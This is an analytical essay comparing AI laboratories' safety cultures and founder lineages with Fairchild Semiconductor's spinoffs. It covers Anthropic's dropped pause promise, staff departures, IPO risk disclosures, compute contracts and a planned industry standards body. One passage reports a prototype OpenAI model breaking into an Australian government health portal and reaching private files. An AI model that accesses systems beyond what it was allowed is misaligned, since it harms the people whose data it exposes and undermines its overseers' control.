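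Leike then moved to Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). He had worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, so his career follows the supposed line of descent between labs more closely than the companies' foundings do. His move is a clear case of sorting, in which a safety researcher unhappy at the parent company joined its spinoff because of what he already believed. Such hires could keep Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI even if newcomers learned nothing from its founders.

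Anthropic also has to divide its computing power, and Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of what it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. In 2023 OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because they have different bases and OpenAI's was a promise rather than a measurement. Still, 6% is a modest share for a company whose founders, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, say they left OpenAI to build a firm that put safety first.

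### Who is still there?

All seven founders were still at Anthropic nearly six years after it started. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists them as the members of the company that will hold the founders' special share after the public offering.

OpenAI had eleven founders, and by the end of 2024 only Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba were still there. A count from that autumn may give two, because Brockman was on leave for several months. At xAI, only Musk remained by the end of March 2026. Founders stayed longest at Anthropic, which has the highest grade of the three, and left fastest at xAI, which has the lowest. Three companies would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and founders' departures may be a result of a company's problems as easily as a cause of them.

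DeepMind changed leaders more recently. Demis Hassabis, who had run it since 2010, became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 5 August 2026, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily management and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, connects the reorganization to delayed models and a series of senior departures.

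Promoting an insider should preserve more of a laboratory's habits than hiring an outsider, but authority over releases may matter more here. Before the change, the index's reviewers had already complained that it was unclear which body inside DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives. If Pichai's direct subordinate now runs the laboratory, a decision to delay Gemini, its main family of models, depends even more on Google, which was losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. It is too early to say whether this has changed how DeepMind handles danger.

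Google lost Jeff Dean, Alphabet's previous chief scientist, at the same time. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reports that Dean and several colleagues are starting Discovery Loop, which will build AI models that improve themselves with little or no human help. Google is investing in it. Because the founders have only just left an established developer, someone could record now which of Google's safety practices they know and check in a few years which of those practices survive at the new company.

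### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also added published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

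Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and might make the world less safe by letting the least careful developers set the pace. It also argued that tests had shown less clearly than it had hoped whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The concern about rivals has some basis, since the institute gave failing grades to several of the companies that would keep going.

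The index's reviewers were not persuaded. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found a similar weakening at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they object to the logic of conditional promises. If two developers each promise to stop only if the other does, both can carry on without breaking their word, and each can give the other as the reason. The companies' newer statements in favour of slowing down have the same problem. They would require several developers in several countries to stop together on terms that outsiders could check, and no company has promised to go first.

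Both sides have a point, and their disagreement depends on what would happen if a single company paused. The old promise was valuable if a pause would shame rivals into following or prompt a government to act, but worth little if rivals would merely take over the customers. No company has tried a pause on a large enough scale to settle the question. A company could avoid some of the critics' charge by saying exactly what lead it considers significant and letting an outsider judge whether it has one.

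OpenAI had already made an exception to its safety promise in 2025 for cases where rivals were less careful, so Anthropic's rewrite brought it closer to OpenAI. Meta also weakened its promise, so competition is a simpler explanation for the trend than descent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have replaced it.

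The founders' departure also can't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise, because all seven were still there, though hiring had made them a tiny fraction of the staff. The promise originated at Anthropic, not OpenAI, and the company gave it up in less than two and a half years, before it had to carry it out. It was the part of the framework that could have been the most burdensome. Many related measures survived, including a compliance officer and outside review of the risk reports, and reviewers still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework.

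### Resignations at Anthropic

The Stanford Project found that long-serving employees tend to leave when a young firm changes its founding model, so a wave of departures after February would suggest that the rewrite changed something employees cared about. The best-known resignations of 2026 don't show such a wave.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, left about two weeks before the new policy took effect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his letter, where he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". He described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, in himself and in society at large as well as at Anthropic, though some reports mention only the company. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* quotes a colleague, Ethan Perez, who credits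 Sharma's work with making Anthropic and other labs considerably safer. Sharma's letter supports the claim that commercial pressure existed at Anthropic, but it doesn't identify a decision in which the company put other goals ahead of safety.

Jacob Coxon was more pointed when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he joined Anthropic earlier in the year partly because of its reputation for safety. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself.

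Coxon is an unusually useful witness because few people have seen both the parent company and its spinoff from the inside so recently. He found them alike in the respect that mattered most to him. But he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and a pretraining researcher may see more of the race than of the safety work. He also judged the companies by whether they should be building such systems at all. Two firms could both fail that standard and still differ considerably in how they test a model or treat an employee who objects.

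Tom Blomfield, who announced in July that he was joining Anthropic to work on computing power, left in November, according to Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026). His departure is no evidence about safety either way. None of the three was a founder or an original employee. The pattern the Stanford researchers described would show up in complete records of who left and how long they had worked there, not in the resignations that attract headlines.

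### What would hold the culture in place?

Anthropic's October 2026 share filing gives some idea of how much it now relies on the founders. It warns investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that risks take up nearly a third of the document. Lawyers have their own reasons to list every danger, because warning investors makes a company harder to sue. In the critical commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

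The founders' voting majority could lapse. If the group that holds their special share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. Until then, in thezvi's view, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Afterwards the trust would run Anthropic, and thezvi expects it to act as a sound governance body rather than one that specializes in AI safety.

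## Where does the comparison with Fairchild fail?

Probably the most serious difference between the two industries is that an AI company's customers can rarely tell whether its precautions work. Customers could test the chips they bought, so chip makers that did careless work lost sales.

### Who rewards a precaution?

Fairchild nearly failed in its second year because a customer found a fault. A Computer History Museum guide (2017) recounts that the company's first order, in early 1958, came from IBM, which wanted 500 transistors at $150 each, built to specifications other makers had been unable to meet. Fairchild then won a place for its transistors in the Minuteman missile's guidance computer. Late that year Autonetics, the computer's contractor, warned that metal flakes from a transistor's casing could short-circuit it. Managers joined the production line to tap every transistor with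 a pencil to check for loose flakes.

Hoerni had written down a better solution in his notebook in December 1957, which was to leave the protective glass on the silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1959*, Fairchild didn't pursue the idea then because it was busy getting its first products into production. The customer's complaint led Hoerni back to it, and by March 1959 he had a working planar transistor. The method became the company's most valuable.

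Large buyers employed engineers to find faults in chips. A history paper from the VIP Club (2021) describes how they tested samples, from several suppliers if possible, under heat, vibration, mechanical shock and long periods of use. For the space programme, manufacturers ran every part for a time before delivery and inspected chips before sealing them, according to *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws*. Customers couldn't see a manufacturer's yield (the share of its chips that worked), but the manufacturer could, and a poor yield raised its costs.

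Buyers can test the reliability of chips because chips are numerous and fail often enough to count. If a buyer tests n chips and none fails, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Testing 3,000 chips without a failure rules out, at that confidence, a rate above one in 1,000. By the same rule, three years without a catastrophe at an AI company rules out only a rate above one a year. Customers would have to wait about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate above one per century. Meanwhile, the company pays for every extra month of testing, but its sales don't reflect the accidents that testing prevents.

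The best reply is that others can reward caution even if ordinary customers can't. Insurers, for example, could charge careful companies less. But International Business Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic warns in its share filing of an incident so costly that the company could not get insurance for it. Insurers might still encourage care over smaller accidents.

Business customers offer mixed evidence. Anthropic had the best safety rating in July 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, but many customers may just like how well Claude writes code. The Pentagon, a large customer, punished Anthropic's restraint by ending its contract. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation among the company's declared risks.

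Recruits may care more about safety. Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some leading engineers, including Jan Leike. Yet Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who says Amodei has worried about new people coming for the money rather than the mission. Meta also attracts many researchers from DeepMind despite a much lower safety grade, so caution can't be those researchers' main concern.

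In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health statistics portal and reached a section that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. On 10 November the government announced that it would require developers of the most advanced models to maintain security controls, report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet decided the start date, the penalties or which companies the rules will cover.

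A government review also suggested a new offence for companies whose models do harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would reward precautions directly, because a company could defend itself by showing the steps it had taken. It would also push all developers towards the same practices, whatever company their founders came from.

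### The cost of starting

Fairchild's founders needed $1.38 million in 1957, about $16 million in today's money. Today, founders who leave a large AI laboratory may raise more than sixty times that before they have a product.

| Company | Money raised | Amount at the time | Approximate 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild Semiconductor | Starting money, 1957 | $1.38 million | $16 million |
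| Intel | Starting money, 1968, by the usual account | $2.5 million | $24 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | Funding since it started in 2024 | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | First large round, 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic | All funding up to October 2026 | $141 billion | At least $141 billion |

The Anthropic figure, from thezvi, is a total over more than five years, so the fairer comparison is with Ineffable, which David Silver started after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Most of the difference comes from the price of computing power. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training one of the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025 and projected that it would approach $1 billion.

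Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are larger still. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The SpaceXAI payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. By thezvi's estimate, Anthropic's commitments for computing power total roughly $800 billion.

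Such commitments could affect safety decisions more than anything the founders learned at OpenAI. If Anthropic owes the monthly fee whether or not a new model is on sale, each month of delay means paying $3.1 billion without the expected income from that model. A founder might remember how OpenAI held back GPT-2, when it had little to lose by waiting, and still decide that Anthropic couldn't afford to do the same. David Hsu, a management professor quoted by CBS News, describes Anthropic as asking investors to fund a race while admitting that the technology could outpace safety.

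There are good reasons to doubt that suppliers control Anthropic. Amazon, Google and other strategic partners would have little formal say, because their class of shares mostly carries no votes and the founders keep their majority. Anthropic also had $131 billion in hand, enough to pay for a long delay. A supplier could still apply pressure through prices or access to computers, but these figures are not evidence that any supplier has changed a safety decision. Dependence on an owner's money also shaped Fairchild, where people left partly because the head office spent the chip division's profits elsewhere.

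Staffing provides some evidence that commercial conditions can make companies alike. SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm, finds that six AI laboratories increasingly resemble large technology companies in how they divide their staff among functions, and employ an even higher proportion of people in recruitment, finance and law. The six include OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, whose founders had worked at different companies, so a common parent is unlikely to explain the resemblance. The report covers job functions, not how staff behave when a model looks dangerous.

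### Ideas from outside the labs

People worried about advanced AI before any of these companies existed. Some were academics. Others belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or wrote on rationalist forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss how to reason better.

At least three founders publicly took the danger seriously before they started or joined an AI company. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, warned in 2008 that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and called for careful preparation to avoid disaster. He co-founded DeepMind two years later. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's announcement, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

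Dario Amodei's record is the most useful for separating sorting from inheritance. In October 2013, before he had worked at Baidu, Google or OpenAI, he took part in a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He was then a biophysics researcher at Stanford. Holden Karnofsky also took part. Amodei's participation shows that he took the subject seriously, but not that he already held his later views on how a company should handle it.

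There is less evidence of what Anthropic's other founders thought about AI risk. Profiles of Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish mostly list degrees and jobs. Kaplan and Chris Olah shared a house with the Amodeis, so they had probably heard the arguments, but they may not have accepted them.

Fairchild had outside sources as well. The Computer History Museum's *1958* explains that Fairchild's founders built their first transistors using techniques from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which they had encountered while working for Shockley. Noyce had also spent nearly three years at Philco, one of the largest transistor makers. These sources mainly supplied methods, whereas the AI community supplied a concern about what the technology might do.

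People still had to turn that concern into a way of working, and they did much of this inside the companies. The common source also doesn't explain why OpenAI split. Altman and Amodei both took the danger seriously before OpenAI existed, but they couldn't agree on how to run the company.

### Staff who keep moving

A spinoff's separation from its parent is harder to study when people keep moving between the two, as they have at the AI laboratories. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

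These ratios are less informative than they look. SignalFire doesn't publish the number of moves behind them or say whether it adjusted for the size of each company. Suppose one company has 4,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and each loses 2% of its engineers to the other. Eighty people move one way and 20 the other, a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at both are equally likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff accounts for some of the flow.

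The SignalFire report draws its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), which covered a later SignalFire report on hiring, cautioned that retention is hard to judge at companies as small and young as OpenAI and Anthropic.

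Newer figures confirm the general direction. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also relies on public information, so it may have missed some people. It leaves out managers and executives, who have more influence over safety decisions.

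Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, the staff is 2.52 times as large after a year, so at least 60% of its members have been there for less than a year. Many of them learned their habits at another laboratory. Any of these recruits could have brought in a practice that Anthropic shares with DeepMind in 2026, without it passing through OpenAI or the founders.

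Safety staff also move between labs. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy team and led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. She now works at Anthropic under Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

Founders can also return to the company they came from. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in the summer of 2026, and Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

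Chip engineers also changed employers often, and Fairchild licensed its planar process to all the major manufacturers, so methods spread even between companies with no common ancestor. The difference is therefore one of degree, and its size is hard to estimate because the patent records researchers used to follow chip inventors don't capture the same moves as LinkedIn profiles.

### A joint standards body

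Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned to write some of their safety rules together. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American organization that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the securities industry oversees brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

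The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

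Li's fuller account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the proposed tasks. The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should keep their existing promises. It might also test models itself. Stan notes that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

If certified auditors could check companies' precautions and publish the results, customers could compare them. But the inspected companies would also pay for and design the inspections. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Li reports a similar worry that the rules could keep out competitors, especially those that let anyone download their models. Mark Zuckerberg objects to the whole approach and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI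 And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

A joint rulebook would also make any similarity between the three companies weaker evidence of inheritance. The chip industry had common standards too, including the test methods that buyers' engineers used, but those tests applied to the finished part and left each maker free to decide how to run its factory.

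### Who pays for a failure?

Most of Fairchild's descendants failed, and the losses fell mainly on their investors and employees. The engineers could find work nearby, and customers could buy from other companies. The failures even helped the industry, because companies with poor routines disappeared and better ones took their business.

An accident at an AI company can harm people who never dealt with it. The Australians whose health system OpenAI's model entered had not chosen OpenAI as a supplier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, but Anthropic warns in its own filing of risks to humanity. If even a small part of that warning is right, we can't rely on careless companies failing one by one until only the careful ones remain.

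Chips could also endanger outsiders. Fairchild's transistors went into missile guidance, and astronauts depended on its integrated circuits to reach the Moon. Some of NASA's advisers opposed using the circuits because they might be unreliable. But the buyers knew what could go wrong and tested the parts before anyone's life depended on them. A faulty chip also could not copy itself or break into other computers.

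### What still holds

Teams leave together in both industries. Fairchild's first general manager, Edward Baldwin, took five colleagues to found Rheem in 1959, according to EEJournal. When Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines, she had already hired about 20 of her team of 60 from OpenAI. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues from his protein research, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says unusually many people are leaving DeepMind to start companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

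Founders take technical methods with them, and the date they leave limits which ones. Fairchild tested its first planar transistor the week after Baldwin left, so Rheem's founders could not have brought a proven planar process. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown left OpenAI more than three years after they had helped show that training from human feedback worked, and Anthropic used the method from the start.
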